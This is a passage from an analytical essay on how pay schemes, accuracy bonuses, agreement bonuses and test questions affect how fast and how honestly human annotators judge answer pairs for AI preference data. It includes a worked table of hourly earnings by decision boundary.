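This is a good reply to anyone who infers irrationality from response times alone, but it does not fully answer Oud and colleagues. If people were already stopping at the best moment, making them stop sooner should not have improved their results. They might still have had reasons to continue that the researchers did not count, such as enjoying the task or wanting to avoid regret.

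Olschewski, Mullett and Stewart also found that people deliberate for too long, in two lottery experiments reported in *Optimal Allocation of Time in Risky Choices under Opportunity Costs*. People responded to the cost of time, but they took too long when they did not know in advance how much the options differed in utility. This suggests that people can adjust their general pace more easily than they can recognise when a particular choice is no longer worth their attention.

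Researchers disagree about whether people lower their boundary for difficult choices when they know about a deadline. In an experiment discussed in *Phantom controllers*, Vassena and colleagues (2020) gave people 750 milliseconds to choose the more valuable of two pairs of patterns. They argued that people should lower their boundary when the values are similar, because otherwise they might miss the deadline and earn nothing. *Phantom controllers* argues that a badly specified model can make people appear to adjust their boundary this way when they don't.

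### How pay changes the best pace

A developer can pay annotators per judgment or per hour, and can add a bonus for accuracy. Suppose every pair has a drift of 0.5, one unit of decision time is 10 seconds, and reading the two answers adds 20 seconds. The table shows an annotator's average hourly earnings under three ways of paying per judgment.

| Boundary | Accuracy | Judgments per hour | 20p per judgment | 20p if right, nothing if wrong | 20p if right, minus 20p if wrong |
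|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 180 | £36.00 | £18.00 | £0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 160 | £32.07 | £19.96 | £7.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 123 | £24.62 | £18.00 | £11.38 |
| 2 | 88% | 71 | £14.27 | £12.57 | £10.87 |

With a fixed payment and no check on accuracy, guessing earns the most, and an annotator who also skips the reading can earn even more. Paying only for right answers helps little, because a guess is right half the time and takes less time than a considered answer. Under that scheme, the best boundary in the table is 0.5, which gives only 62% accuracy. Deducting money for wrong answers makes guessing worthless and moves the best boundary above 1.

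These calculations assume that annotators care only about their hourly earnings. Many people try to do good work even when nobody checks it, and a developer may refuse to rehire those who seem careless. Participants in Oud and colleagues' studies also didn't respond to incentives when dividing their time. Pay per judgment might therefore make people work faster in general, but not especially on the pairs where haste does the least harm.

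An hourly wage removes the direct reward for speed, because annotators earn the same amount wherever they set the boundary. It does not reward accuracy, so a bored annotator could still rush judgments and rest between them. If the employer also requires a minimum number of judgments per hour, annotators again have a reason to lower the boundary. Hourly pay can also encourage them to work too slowly, which is especially wasteful on near-ties.

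The developer might accept hasty judgments and collect more of them. In the example, one annotator with a boundary of 2 is right 88% of the time and takes about 50 seconds per pair. Annotators with a boundary of 1 can together reach the same accuracy if the developer keeps adding votes until one answer leads by two, which takes 3.3 votes on average. The total decision time is the same as for the careful annotator, but every voter also has to read the answers, which raises the total working time to about 96 seconds.

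This calculation assumes that annotators have the same preferences and make independent errors. When their preferences differ, several quick opinions may be more useful than one careful one, because even a perfectly consistent annotator can't represent everyone else. But each additional annotator has to be paid to read the text, so rushing judgments is a poor way to save money on long texts.

### Bonuses without a right answer

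To pay annotators for accuracy, a developer needs to know which answer is right. This is possible when one answer contains a factual error or broken code. It is harder when the choice is a matter of taste, so a developer might reward agreement with other annotators instead.

Such a bonus can discourage honest answers. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A, and the bonus depends on matching the majority of three others. Someone who prefers B has a 78% chance of a bonus if they say A and a 22% chance if they say B. If they can guess what others will like, they earn more by saying A. The developer would see higher agreement and might mistake it for a larger difference in quality between the answers.

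When annotators earn a bonus for agreeing with each other, thinking longer about an exact tie cannot improve their chance of earning it, because the others are equally likely to choose either answer. They therefore have good reason to move on quickly. They also have an incentive to look for a shared rule, such as choosing the longer answer, which would increase everyone's bonuses without adding information about the answers' quality.

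Developers can instead use the obvious test questions described earlier, but these catch random clicking much better than haste. In the model, an annotator with a boundary of 1 is right on 98% of pairs with a drift of 2, and so has a 70% chance of passing 20 such tests without a mistake. On ordinary pairs with a drift of 0.5, the same annotator is right only 73% of the time, compared with 88% for someone with a boundary of 2.

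Moderately hard test questions would separate hasty annotators from careful ones better, as long as the developer is confident of the answers. One mistake would still be weak evidence of haste, because careful annotators also get 12% of these questions wrong. The developer would need to judge annotators on many questions rather than withhold a payment after a single error.

Developers cannot use naturally occurring response times to measure how much harm hurrying does. MultiPref's annotators could slow down for hard pairs, so even a strong relationship between speed and agreement would have reflected the effects of both time taken and difficulty.

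A developer could separate the two by randomly assigning annotators to different pay schemes or time limits and showing them the same pairs. Repeating some pairs later under the same conditions would also measure how often annotators reverse their choices. The pairs should range from near-ties to obvious winners, because the model predicts that hurrying will harm judgments most on pairs between those extremes.
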